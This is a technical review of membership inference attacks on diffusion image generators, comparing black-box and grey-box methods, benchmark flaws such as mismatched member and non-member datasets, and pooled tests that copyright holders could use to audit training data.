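A customer of a commercial image service has only black-box access. In older black-box attacks, designed for GANs, the attacker generated random images and checked whether any came close to the suspect image. These attacks failed on diffusion models with thousands of training images. Newer attacks steer the model towards the suspect image. The attacker either describes the image in a prompt, uploads it and asks for variations, or supplies starting noise derived from it. The output should be closer to the suspect image if the model was trained on it.

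### Asking for the image by its caption

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Text-to-image Generation Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2022) introduced the first attacks of this kind. The attacker has an image but not its caption, so they generate one with BLIP, a captioning model, and use it as a prompt to get one picture from the target model. A small classifier, trained on images of known membership, then predicts whether the original image was in the training data. Against a latent diffusion model trained on LAION images, the classifier was right 98% of the time when it used features from an image-recognition network and 71% of the time when it compared pixels.

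The 98% success rate probably has little to do with membership. The members were faces from LAION and the non-members were faces from MS-COCO. The best version of the attack gives the classifier the features of the suspect image and the generated image side by side, so it can learn which collection the suspect image came from without using the generated one. Even a version that uses only the generated image was right 83.5% of the time, perhaps because captions of MS-COCO photographs produce recognisably different images. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) cites this work as an example of how mismatched groups can produce a very high success rate.

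Pang and Wang (2025), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, drew both groups from the same dataset and attacked models that they had fine-tuned themselves. The two also worked on GSA, the gradient attack. Their black-box attack goes as follows:

1. Use the image's caption as the prompt. If the caption is unknown, a captioning program, BLIP-2, writes one.
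2. Generate three pictures from the prompt.
3. Divide the suspect image and each generated picture into small patches, extract features from every patch with a recognition network, and compute the similarity of matching patches.
4. Average the similarities over the three pictures and pass the resulting list to a test.

The attacker can test an image's list of similarities in three ways. The threshold test averages the list and flags the image as a member if the average is high enough. The distribution test checks whether the similarities are more typical of known members or known non-members. It resembles LiRA, but it pools all images into two groups, so it doesn't correct for the difficulty of a particular image. The classifier test trains a small neural network on the lists and usually worked best. For all three, the attacker fine-tunes a shadow model on auxiliary data to learn what members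 look like.

The four scenarios differ in whether the attacker knows the caption and in where the auxiliary data comes from. These are the results of the classifier test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on celebrity faces, captioned Wikipedia images (WIT) or MS-COCO:

| Scenario | Caption | Auxiliary data | Faces: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR | WIT: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR | MS-COCO: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
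| I | Known | Half from the target's training set | 0.93, 49% | 0.84, 22% | 0.93, 61% |
| II | Unknown | Half from the target's training set | 0.94, 61% | 0.85, 15% | 0.92, 56% |
| III | Known | Similar images, none from the training set | 0.94, 52% | 0.83, 29% | 0.89, 30% |
| IV | Unknown | Similar images, none from the training set | 0.93, 60% | 0.83, 25% | 0.74, 16% |

With a different recognition network, the AUC on faces in scenario I rose to 0.95, the highest that Pang and Wang report.

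The target models were very easy to attack because each had trained on only 100 images for 500 passes. The test also used only 100 non-members, so a 1% FPR allows one false alarm and the TPRs are rough. When the training set grew to 1,000 faces, the attack's accuracy fell to a little over 60%, even with known captions.

Scenarios II and IV, in which the caption is unknown, still assume that the attacker can fine-tune BLIP-2 on the auxiliary data so that it writes captions in the style of the training set. Without this fine-tuning, the AUC on faces fell from 0.93 to about 0.60 in both scenarios. Knowing the target's design matters less. With shadow models built on Kandinsky, a different image generator, the AUC on faces was still between 0.85 and 0.87.

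Pang and Wang support the attack with a proof that a model should reconstruct members more closely than non-members. But the proof concerns the clean image the model estimates from a noisy copy of the suspect image, and only a grey-box attacker would see that estimate. In the attack itself, generation starts from fresh noise, and the caption is the only link to the suspect image. Two photographs can fit the same caption and look nothing alike, so the attack depends on the model having learned to associate the caption with one picture. A model may well have learned this if it was trained on each picture 500 times, but probably not if it was trained on each only once or twice.

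The attack was also tested on seven models from Civitai, a website where people share fine-tuned models. Each of the seven imitates an artist or a style, and the AUC was between 0.86 and 0.91. But the non-members were pictures unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so the attack could succeed by detecting the style a model imitates, such as van Gogh's. This may help an artist who suspects imitation, but it doesn't show which paintings the developer used.

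### Averaging variations of the suspect image

Some services accept an image and return variations of it. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models*, designed an attack for these services, ReDiffuse. They assume the service adds random noise to the uploaded image at some level t, denoises it and returns the result. The attacker requests n variations of the suspect image, averages them pixel by pixel and measures the distance between the average and the original. A small distance counts as evidence of membership.

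The reason for averaging is easiest to see when the service denoises in a single step. Call the suspect image x and the variation x̂. Substituting the mixing formula into the formula for the estimated clean image gives

x̂ − x = √((1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t) · (ε − ε_θ(x_t, t))

The variation therefore differs from the original by the denoiser's error times a constant. Part of this error changes with every draw of noise, and averaging n variations reduces that part by a factor of √n. The rest is a systematic error that is the same in every variation, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Li and colleagues argue that training removes the systematic error on members but not on non-members, because only the error on members adds to the training loss, and training can adjust the network's weights to cancel it.

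Suppose the random part has a typical size of 3 for every image, and the systematic part has a size of 0 for members and 1 for non-members. A single variation is then about 3 away from a member and √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.2 away from a non-member, a very small difference. The average of ten variations is about 0.9 away from a member and 1.4 away from a non-member.

The formula for the ideal denoiser leads to the same conclusion. At moderate noise, one step returns an isolated member unchanged but replaces a non-member with training images, and averaging more variations does not bring the result closer to the original.

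The argument is weaker for real networks. It assumes that training brings the gradient of the loss to zero on each training image separately, but training reduces the total loss over all images, and errors on different images can pull the weights in opposite directions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic error of exactly zero is a strong assumption, and expect only that the error is smaller for members than for non-members.

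In tests on small models, ReDiffuse averaged ten variations with t set to 200. On CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 0.96 and identified 40.7% of members at 1% FPR, the same share as SecMI and less than PIAN's 50.4%. But the attacker needed labelled images as well as the variation service, because the attack, like the neural version of SecMI, used a ResNet-18 trained on 20% of the labelled images to classify the differences.

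ReDiffuse worked without this classifier on a diffusion transformer, which uses a transformer as its denoiser. Li and colleagues trained one on 100,000 ImageNet pictures and measured the distance directly. At 256 by 256 pixels, ReDiffuse had an AUC of 0.97 and identified 47.3% of members at 1% FPR, while SecMI had an AUC of 0.88 and identified 16.3%. At the usual batch size of 256 for this design, the model would have made nearly 770 passes over its training images.

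The result on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is much less convincing. ReDiffuse had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for SecMI and PIA, but the members came from LAION and the non-members from MS-COCO. Li and colleagues also set t to 10, where the noise has a weight of only about 0.1, and averaging made no difference. With so little noise, much of the difference between the original and the variation probably comes from the detail that the encoder and decoder lose on every image. The attack may have measured how well images from each dataset survive this compression. When Qi and colleagues ran ReDiffuse on three versions of Stable Diffusion with better-matched groups, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51.

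ReDiffuse is also one of the few attacks tried on a commercial service. Li and colleagues sent DALL-E 2 thirty famous paintings, which they assumed were in its training set, and thirty pictures that Stable Diffusion 3 had generated from the paintings' titles. The AUC was 0.76 or 0.88, depending on how they measured distance. They concede that some of the paintings may not be members and that the two groups may differ in other ways. Famous paintings also have many copies online, so the model may have trained on each one many times, and the result may not hold for a picture that appeared once on a photographer's website.

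### Choosing the starting noise

Generation normally starts from noise that the service draws at random. In the attack of Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, the attacker supplies it. The group, which had earlier proposed the frequency filter, targets fine-tuned models whose original version is public:

1. Run DDIM inversion on the suspect image with the public model and the image's caption. The result looks like noise but depends on the image.
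2. Send this noise and the caption to the target model, which generates a picture from them.
3. Measure the distance between the picture and the suspect image. A small distance counts as evidence of membership.

The attacker can't query the target's denoiser, so they have to invert the candidate image into noise using the public model from which the target was fine-tuned. The target can still use this noise because fine-tuning changes the model only moderately. The target generates just one picture. The attacker needs no shadow models, only some images of known membership to set the threshold.

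Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several small datasets and compared their attack with a version that starts from random noise, with SecMI, and with Pang and Wang's classifier test.

| Attack, with captions | Pokémon: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR | MS-COCO: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR | Flickr: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI (grey-box) | 0.833, 12.9% | 0.894, 16.8% | 0.764, 14.4% |
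| Pang and Wang, classifier | 0.607, 7.3% | 0.731, 14.6% | 0.638, 5.2% |
| Random starting noise | 0.557, 6.5% | 0.622, 7.0% | 0.573, 5.0% |
| Noise from inversion | 0.824, 14.0% | 0.905, 21.8% | 0.762, 16.0% |

The last two rows differ only in the choice of noise, so that choice accounts for most of the attack's success. The table also shows that Pang and Wang's results depended heavily on tiny training sets. Their classifier did much worse on these models, which were trained on 416 to 2,500 images, than on models trained on 100.

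Lian and colleagues attribute the effect to a flaw in the noise schedule. At Stable Diffusion's highest noise level, the image still has a weight of 0.068, so the network never trains on pure noise and can learn to use the faint trace of the picture that remains. This may contribute, but a simpler explanation is that fine-tuning moves the model towards the new training images and away from other pictures. DDIM inversion encodes an image so that the same model can rebuild it, so the fine-tuned model would rebuild members more closely even if the schedule ended in pure noise. Testing a model with such a schedule would help separate the two explanations.

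The attack depends heavily on the caption and less on the exact base model. With captions written by BLIP, the AUC on MS-COCO fell from 0.905 to 0.635. The AUC was still 0.89 with noise from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.88 with noise from version 2.1, but only 0.77 with two models built on the larger SDXL.

In one test, they applied a defence that monitors memorization during training and adjusts the training in response. On MS-COCO, it lowered SecMI's AUC from 0.894 to 0.512, but their own attack's AUC only from 0.905 to 0.867. A developer who tested the defence only against SecMI would wrongly conclude that it prevented membership inference.

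### Rewording the caption to find pre-training data

The attacks by Pang and Wang and by Lian and colleagues test whether an image was in a fine-tuning set, whose images the model has usually seen many times. Qi and colleagues' attack, SD-MIA, looks for images from the much larger pre-training set. The attacker sends only prompts and does not alter the suspect image. Qi and colleagues argue that a model links a training image's caption, and close rewordings of it, to that one image. Rewording a member's caption should therefore change the generated image less than rewording a non-member's.

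They checked this idea with access to the inside of Stable Diffusion by shifting the numerical representation of the caption directly. Small shifts hardly affected how often the model reconstructed members, but reconstructions of non-members became much rarer. The attack itself produces such shifts through ordinary language:

1. Take the image's caption, or have BLIP-2 write one.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-5, to reword it in three ways: with different phrasing, with a different artistic style, and with a different subject. Discard rewordings that stray too far from the original.
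3. Generate ten pictures from each reworded caption.
4. Compare each picture with the suspect image, using features of both images and of captions written for them, and average only the highest similarities.
5. Subtract the similarity obtained with the original caption. A small drop counts as evidence of membership.

Keeping only the highest similarities makes the score depend less on unlucky draws of noise. It also assumes that a model sampled often enough will occasionally generate an image close to a member, but almost never one close to a non-member.

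To match members and non-members, Qi and colleagues used LAION-mi, an existing benchmark for Stable Diffusion 1.x whose non-members resemble its LAION members. For newer models, they built FlickrMIA-25, with members from LAION and non-members that appeared on Flickr after 1 January 2025. They filtered the images so that both groups had similar features, then trained a simple classifier to tell the groups apart without using an image generator. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time on LAION-mi and 51.8% on FlickrMIA-25, close to guessing.

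| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (LAION-mi): AUC, TPR at 5% FPR | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (FlickrMIA-25): AUC, TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.529, 6.5% | 0.421, 1.2% |
| SecMI | 0.555, 5.1% | 0.347, 2.1% |
| ReDiffuse | 0.513, 5.7% | 0.453, 3.0% |
| Pang and Wang | 0.610, 14.4% | 0.467, 1.5% |
| SD-MIA | 0.662, 15.8% | 0.669, 18.3% |

SD-MIA had the highest AUC on both models, ahead of grey-box attacks that have far more access to the model. But on Stable Diffusion 1.4, its TPR lead over Pang and Wang's attack was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, about 4 percentage points for each attack.

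SecMI's AUC of 0.347 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 casts doubt on FlickrMIA-25, because it means that the Flickr non-members tended to look more like members than the real members did. The most likely reason is that the Flickr pictures are easier to denoise, a difference that the simple classifier missed. Other differences between the collections, such as how people word captions, could likewise have helped SD-MIA. SD-MIA's result on LAION-mi is therefore better evidence, since the plain loss attack is close to guessing on that dataset.

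An AUC of 0.66 is too low for judging single images. If an auditor ran the attack on 10,000 images of which 100 were members, a 5% FPR would produce 495 false alarms and about 16 correct detections. Membership is easier to judge for sets of images. Qi and colleagues report an AUC above 0.95 for deciding whether a set of 30 images was in the training data, which would suit an artist with a portfolio. But combining images strengthens any bias as well as the membership signal, so the portfolio would need to be compared with very similar pictures that the developer can't have used.

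Qi and colleagues also ran SD-MIA on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, and it did better than Pang and Wang's attack. They treated the LAION images as members, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the models trained on them. SD-MIA can also be used on models that aren't diffusion models. Its AUC was 0.587 on Infinity, a generator that predicts an image piece by piece.

### How much more than a prompt box each attack needs

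All of these attacks use finished images alone, but they require different controls over how the service makes them.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Images generated per suspect image | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A prompt | 1 | Known members and non-members |
| Pang and Wang | A prompt | 3 | A shadow model, and the caption or a captioning program tuned to the training set's style |
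| SD-MIA | Reworded prompts | At least 30 | A caption, a language model and a threshold |
| ReDiffuse | The suspect image and, where possible, a noise level | 10 | A threshold or a trained classifier |
| Noise as a Probe | A prompt and the starting noise | 1 | The caption, a related public model and a threshold |

The attacks by Wu and colleagues and by Pang and Wang, along with SD-MIA, need only a service that accepts text prompts. ReDiffuse needs a service that accepts an image and adds a moderate amount of noise to it. Li and colleagues found that the attack becomes less accurate when the noise level is too high, so a service with a fixed, high setting could defeat it. A service that lets the customer choose a low setting may reveal almost as much as grey-box access. If a model works directly on pixels and denoises in one step, the squared distance between a variation and the original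 is exactly the training loss times a known constant, so the attacker could run the loss attack without seeing the noise or the denoiser's output. Additional denoising steps and a latent model's decoder make this relationship less exact.

Noise as a Probe requires the most unusual control, because the attacker must supply the full array of starting noise. A seed number isn't enough, since it only selects a random array and can't carry traces of a chosen picture. Lian and colleagues note that Diffusers, a widely used open-source library, accepts custom noise. But anyone who runs the target model through Diffusers on their own computer also has its weights and doesn't need a black-box attack. The attack is mainly useful against a hosted model whose operator accepts custom noise but returns only images.

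A service may change a user's prompt before passing it to the model. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI lists "prompt transformations" among DALL-E 3's safety measures, and that Google applies safeguards for celebrities to both prompts and finished images. An attacker who asks for a portrait of a famous person may get a refusal instead of a picture. Prompt rewriting is a particular problem for SD-MIA, which measures the effect of small changes in wording, because the service may make larger changes of its own.

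## CopyMark: the attacks tested on pre-trained models

Most of the results so far come from models that researchers trained or fine-tuned on small image collections, repeating each image many times. An artist who suspects a company of using their work is usually asking about a large generator that saw each of its several hundred million training images only once or a few times. In 2024, Liang and You released CopyMark, a benchmark that runs the main grey-box and white-box attacks on these larger models, where SecMI and PIA did little better than guessing.

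### Two flaws in earlier tests

The first flaw Liang and You point out is over-training. The CIFAR-10 model in the SecMI experiments was trained for 4,096 passes over 25,000 images, and the one in the GSA experiments for 400 passes over 8,000. By their count, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained for one pass over about 600 million. An attack that works on the small models may therefore have almost no signal to measure on the large one.

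The second flaw affects the tests that did use a large model. Duan and colleagues ran SecMI on the original Stable Diffusion with 2,500 members from LAION and 2,500 non-members from MS-COCO. They got an AUC of 0.707 on version 1.4 and 0.701 on version 1.5, identified more than 18% of members at 1% FPR, and concluded that the attack still works on large pre-trained models. The PIA experiments used the same two collections, but these contain different kinds of pictures, and images with more fine detail get higher scores from both attacks. If the MS-COCO pictures are more detailed on average, the attacks would tend to classify them as non-members even when run on a model trained on neither collection.

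### Finding non-members for Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's developers did not set aside a test set, so a fair test needs non-members from somewhere else. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues built the LAION-mi dataset for this purpose in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*. They took the non-members from a part of LAION that the developers had not used. The pictures in that part had captions in other languages, which LAION's makers later machine-translated into English.

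1. They collected about 160,000 of these pictures with an aesthetic score above 5, the same cut-off that Stable Diffusion's developers used in the later stages of training.
2. They searched LAION for close matches to each picture and discarded it if one with an English caption was too similar, since the model might have trained on that copy. This removed about three-quarters of the pictures and left 42,500. They then checked 300 at random and found no duplicates.
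3. They trained a classifier to tell members' captions from translated ones, and kept only the members whose captions it mistook for translations. After three rounds, they had 40,000 members out of roughly 5 million examined.

Before the third step, a simple classifier could separate the captions with 90% accuracy. Afterwards, its accuracy was close to chance on both captions and images. Some members may still be mislabelled. LAION lists web addresses instead of storing the pictures, and about 10% of the links were dead when Dubiński and colleagues tried them, so Stable Diffusion's developers may not have downloaded every picture on the list. A few false members would make an attack look slightly weaker than it is.

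Dubiński and colleagues then ran the same attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on a copy they had fine-tuned on 633 Pokémon pictures. At 1% FPR, the plain loss threshold identified 80.9% of the Pokémon members but only 1.9% of the LAION-mi members. An attack that partly denoises the image and measures the error in the latent identified 99.5% and 2.4%, respectively. The best result on LAION-mi was 2.5%, compared with 1% for guessing. An attack that generates a picture from the caption and compares it with the original identified 12.0% of the Pokémon members and 0.35% of the LAION-mi members. These figures are averages over many random subsets, because results on individual subsets could differ almost tenfold.

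Dubiński and colleagues ran attacks on their own dataset a year before CopyMark, although Liang and You write that they did not. Those tests already showed how misleading small fine-tunes can be. CopyMark mainly adds attacks designed for diffusion models, more target models and stricter controls.

### CopyMark's five setups

CopyMark repeats two setups from earlier papers and adds three new ones.

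| Target model | Members | Non-members | Passes over the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A latent diffusion model of faces | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ, another face collection | 500 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION | MS-COCO | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION | LAION, translated captions | 1 |
| CommonCanvas-XL-C | CommonCatalog, about 2.5 million Creative Commons images | MS-COCO | 1 |
| Kohaku-XL-Epsilon | HakuBooru, 5.2 million comic images | HakuBooru, images left out of training | 1 |

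In each setup, Liang and You use 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members to choose the attack's threshold or train its classifier, then test the attack on another 2,500 of each. Many earlier papers used the same images to choose the threshold and report the results. That makes little difference to an attack with one threshold, but a trained classifier can memorize its training images. CopyMark's version of GSA runs this risk because it trains its classifier on known members and non-members of the target model's training set instead of using shadow models.

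Liang and You also include a "blind" classifier, a check that Das, Zhang and Tramèr proposed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). It is an ordinary image-recognition network trained to tell members from non-members from the images alone. It never queries the target model, so it can't detect whether that model was trained on an image. If it does as well as an attack, the attack's success may come entirely from differences between the member and non-member collections.

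The table shows SecMI's and PIA's AUC, and the share of unseen members and non-members that GSA1 and the blind classifier flagged as members.

| Setup | SecMI, AUC | PIA, AUC | GSA1: members, non-members flagged | Blind: members, non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ | 0.613 | 0.625 | 95%, 1% | 99%, 1% |
| Stable Diffusion, LAION and MS-COCO | 0.699 | 0.762 | 86%, 10% | 90%, 12% |
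| Stable Diffusion, LAION only | 0.523 | 0.535 | 70%, 27% | 46%, 39% |
| CommonCanvas | 0.500 | 0.518 | 89%, 31% | 88%, 16% |
| Kohaku-XL | 0.501 | 0.505 | 57%, 42% | 42%, 31% |

The two Stable Diffusion rows are the most informative because they use the same model and attacks with non-members from different sources. Switching the non-members from MS-COCO to LAION brought SecMI and PIA close to guessing. At 1% FPR, the share of members caught fell from 28.9% to 1.3% for SecMI and from 31.2% to 1.3% for PIA. On the unseen images, SecMI's threshold flagged 27 of the 2,500 members and 22 of the 2,500 non-members. CopyMark also includes PFAMI, which compares an image's loss with the loss on cropped versions of it. PFAMI's AUC was 0.917 on the face model and 0.510 on the LAION-only setup.

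The blind classifier did better than every attack in both of the older setups, so a high score there is weak evidence that an attack detects membership.

GSA's results are harder to interpret. Both versions perfectly separated members from non-members among the images used to train their classifiers, but this shows only that the classifiers had memorized those images. On unseen images in the LAION-only setup, they wrongly flagged between 27% and 42% of non-members. The results table has two different entries for each version in this setup, although GSA's classifier outputs only a yes or a no and should have produced one. GSA's balanced accuracy was about 72% by the better entry and 57% by the worse, compared with 53% for the blind classifier, so the gradients may contain some information about membership. But the gradients also depend on the captions, which the blind classifier doesn't use.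 The non-members' captions are translations, so any trace of translation left after filtering could help GSA. A blind classifier that also uses the captions would be a fairer comparison.

The members and non-members in the last two setups are less well matched than Liang and You suggest. In the CommonCanvas setup, the blind classifier separated the two groups almost as well as it separated LAION from MS-COCO. Liang and You call the mismatch there minor because a simple boundary drawn through features from CLIP, a network that relates images to text, put only 61% of members and 56% of non-members on the correct side. Given the blind classifier's result, GSA1's result on CommonCanvas is no evidence that it detects membership.

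The CopyMark paper describes the Kohaku-XL setup as having no mismatch between members and non-members. Yet the blind classifier flagged 42% of members and 31% of non-members, an 11-point gap that is far too large to be chance with 2,500 images in each group. One possible cause is that the members and non-members come from different ranges of image IDs. If the IDs follow upload order, the groups come from different periods and may differ in style. GSA1's gap was 15 points, not much larger than the blind classifier's.

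SecMI and PIA scored close to 0.5 in both of these setups, so the mismatch didn't help them, though it could have hidden a weak signal if the non-members were easier to denoise. The LAION-only setup is the best evidence that the two attacks fail on a large pre-trained model.

### Why one pass leaves so little

Liang and You give two reasons why loss-based attacks fail. A single training pass lowers the loss on each member only slightly, and the random noise added during the test may change the score by more than that. The second reason applies to the plain loss attack but not to SecMI and PIA, which add no random noise. For them, the more likely obstacle is that images differ in difficulty, which can hide the effect of membership even on over-trained models.

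"One pass" is approximate. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 first trained for 431,000 steps on the English part of LAION, then for 515,000 and 225,000 steps on pictures with high aesthetic scores. They also cite an estimate that about 30% of the images in the English part are duplicates. Some pictures were therefore used in many more training steps than others, and an average over 2,500 members is a poor measure of how detectable the most repeated ones are. An attack that detected only those pictures would still be useful to their owners, but the TPR at low FPR shows no sign of a large group of such detectable pictures in CopyMark's sample.

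The attacks' settings may also have affected CopyMark's results. CopyMark ran SecMI at t = 50, while Duan and colleagues used t = 100, and a better noise level greatly raised PIA's AUC on fine-tuned models. But other groups have also found the attacks close to guessing on LAION-mi. Lian and colleagues tested their frequency filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members from the dataset. They report that the attacks the filter was meant to strengthen "completely failed", so it had very little to improve. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, SecMI's AUC on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 0.555.

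Qi and colleagues also tested their own attack, SD-MIA, with ten non-members for every member. Its AUC stayed at 0.66, which they take as a sign of robustness. However, AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of members, so the result doesn't show how many of the flagged images would be members.

Researchers have only partly changed how they test. Rao and colleagues drew non-members for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the translated part of LAION, and filtered them by aesthetic score, watermark likelihood and how well the caption fits the picture. *ReproMIA* (2026) still pairs LAION with MS-COCO, following the PIA experiments. Joseph and Hoshen present temporal self-calibration as a method for when no earlier checkpoint exists, as when testing for membership in a large model's original training set. But every target in their main comparisons is a small model or a fine-tune.

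### One dataset, four different results

Even among small models, an attack's score depends heavily on which model it targets. Four groups have run SecMI on models trained on the unlabelled part of STL-10, with every picture shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Tested by | Members | Training steps | SecMI, AUC | SecMI, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 50,000 | Default settings | 0.881 | 10.9% |
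| Rao and colleagues | 50,000 | 18,000 | 0.852 | 21.7% |
| Do and Alabi | 10,000 | 18,000 | 0.982 | 57.8% |
| Joseph and Hoshen | 50,000 | 1,600,000 | 0.681 | 3.0% |

The smaller training set probably explains much of the high score that Do and Alabi report. It can't explain the differences among the others, which all have 50,000 members. The length of training can't explain them either. Joseph and Hoshen trained for about 4,000 passes, and at their batch size of 128, the model of Rao and colleagues would have made only about 46. Joseph and Hoshen's model was still much harder to attack, although their own tests on CIFAR-10 found that more passes made a model easier to attack.

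Random flips during training lower SecMI's score, but Duan and colleagues also used them by default and still got 0.881. The attack may also differ, because Rao and colleagues, like Do and Alabi, write SecMI's formula with a random noise term that the original attack doesn't have. Rao and colleagues reused the official code where they could, so the difference may be only in the description.

A new attack that beats SecMI's published AUC on "STL-10" may therefore only have been tested on a model that was easier to attack. Only comparisons on the same trained model show which attack is better, and even those results may not hold for a large generator.

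### Fine-tuned models do leak

Membership inference can still work on some models people use, despite CopyMark's results. Many image generators in circulation are versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on a few hundred or a few thousand pictures, and these can be very easy to attack. Reference-model calibration, which compares a model with its version before fine-tuning, identified nearly every member in the test with 2,500 MS-COCO pictures. This test is realistic for someone who owns a picture used in such fine-tuning.

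The attacks' success depends on how many times the model was trained on the picture. Kohaku-XL is also a fine-tune, of the large generator SDXL, but it was trained for only one pass over its 5.2 million comic images. SecMI and PIA failed on it just as they did on Stable Diffusion. The successful tests on MS-COCO fine-tunes used models trained for at least 20 passes. Nobody has run reference-model calibration on Kohaku-XL, but an attacker could try it because the developers of SDXL have released the original model.

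### Pooling weak signals over many images

An AUC of 0.523 is useless for judging one picture, but it is slightly above 0.5, and small differences become detectable when averaged over many pictures. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow two bell curves of the same width. An AUC of A then means that the curves' centres are

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(A)

standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If an auditor compares the average score of n suspect pictures with that of n pictures known to be non-members, the expected difference is d · √(n/2) standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting real use and only a 1% chance of a false alarm, the auditor needs this to be about 3.17, which gives

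n = 2 · (3.17 / d)²

With SecMI, which has an AUC of 0.523, the auditor would need about 3,000 pictures in each group. With PIA, at 0.535, the auditor would need about 1,300, and with an attack at 0.66, only about 60. A stock-photo agency could supply enough pictures for any of these attacks, but an individual artist would need the strongest one.

Dubiński, Kowalczuk, Boenisch and Dziedzic turned this idea into a practical test in *CDI: Copyrighted Data Identification in Diffusion Models* (2025). The owner supplies pictures they have published, which the developer may have used, and similar pictures they have never published. The procedure has four steps:

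1. Compute the scores of several membership attacks, along with some additional measurements, for every picture in both groups.
2. Use part of each group to train a small model that combines these numbers into one score.
3. Apply the small model to the remaining pictures.
4. Run a statistical test of whether the published pictures have higher average scores than the unpublished ones.

They report that 70 pictures can be enough to show, with more than 99% confidence, that a model trained on the collection. This is close to the 60 calculated above for an AUC of 0.66, so the combined score must separate the groups far better than SecMI or PIA does alone.

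The unpublished group is the weak point because photographers tend to publish their best pictures and keep the rest, so the two groups may differ before any model is involved. The scoring model in the second step could learn that difference, and a large sample would make even a tiny difference statistically significant. If the choice of which pictures to publish shifted the scores by 0.08 standard deviations, a test with 3,000 pictures per group would wrongly flag a developer who hadn't used the pictures about as often as it would detect real use with SecMI. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* aims to remove the need for an unpublished group.

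A control model can reveal this kind of bias. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which compares its method with CDI, pools membership scores to show that somebody copied or fine-tuned an owner's model. For each small model, the owner keeps 1,000 to 5,000 training images as evidence. Reference models trained on other data show what the scores look like when the images were not in the training set. A photographer could do something similar by running the same test on a generator released before they took any of the pictures. If the published group also scores higher there, training did not cause the difference.

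## What access each attack presumes, and who has it

The table lists what the main attacks on diffusion models need, besides a calibration set for choosing the threshold. It starts with attacks with access only to finished images, then covers those that query the denoiser, and ends with GSA, which needs gradients.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | What comes back | Queries per image | What else the attacker needs |
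|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and Wang | The caption, as a prompt | Images | 3 | A shadow model, and a captioning program if the caption is unknown |
| SD-MIA | Reworded captions | Images | 30 or more | A caption and a language model |
| ReDiffuse | The suspect image and, where possible, a noise level | Images | 10 | For small models, known members to train a classifier |
| Noise as a Probe | The caption and the starting noise | An image | 1 | A related public model |
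| Training loss | A noisy image | Predicted noise | 1 to 20 | Nothing |
| LiRA | A noisy image | Predicted noise | 1 or more | Shadow models (16 in the main test) |
| SecMI | The image at successive noise levels | Predicted noise | 12 | For the neural version, a fifth of the members |
| PIA and PIAN | The clean image, then a noisy one | Predicted noise | 2 | Nothing |
| SimA | The clean image (noisy copies for SimA-MC) | Predicted noise | 1 (10 or 30 for SimA-MC) | Nothing |
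| DIME | The scaled image and slightly altered copies | Predicted noise | 2 to 31 | Known members to tune three settings |
| CLiD | A noisy image with several captions | Predicted noise | 15 | The original caption and a shadow model |
| LoFIT | A noisy image with several captions | Predicted noise | 32 to 752 | The original caption |
| Reference-model calibration | A noisy image, to two models | Predicted noise | 2 to 20 | The checkpoint before fine-tuning |
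| Temporal self-calibration | The image at three noise levels | Predicted noise | 15 | Nothing |
| GSA | The image at ten noise levels | Gradients | 10, plus 1 or 10 backward passes | Shadow models |

The query counts in the first four rows are numbers of generated images, so they aren't comparable with the counts in the other rows. The last column can matter more than the access level. For example, someone who has downloaded a model but doesn't have the original caption gains little from CLiD or LoFIT. They can still run SecMI, PIA or temporal self-calibration.

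### One attack, three labels

Researchers disagree on how to classify even the simplest attack, which thresholds the training loss. Matsumoto and colleagues call it white-box, as do Guo, Han and Wu in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (2026). Rao and colleagues list it among the grey-box attacks. Sablayrolles and colleagues, writing about classifiers, use "black-box" for any attacker who can see the loss. Duan and colleagues avoid the choice by calling SecMI "query-based". Kong and colleagues use the same term for PIA and add that the attack is "not fully end-to-end black-box".

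Two of the papers, by Rao and colleagues and by Do and Alabi, use "grey-box" in two senses. The attacker in their threat models has neither the weights nor the internal activations, but in surveying earlier work they say that grey-box attackers generally have the weights, internal representations or both. The inconsistency doesn't affect their measurements, since neither SimA nor DIME uses the weights, but it leaves unclear who could carry out the attacks.

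### Who can query a denoiser without having the weights

The papers on the four main grey-box attacks differ on who has the access these attacks need. Duan and colleagues concede that companies normally offer diffusion models as black-box services, so an attacker is unlikely to see the intermediate results that SecMI needs. Kong and colleagues hope this will change. They point out that some methods for filling in missing parts of a picture, or for classifying pictures, use a diffusion model's intermediate outputs, and suggest that future services might provide these outputs for such uses.

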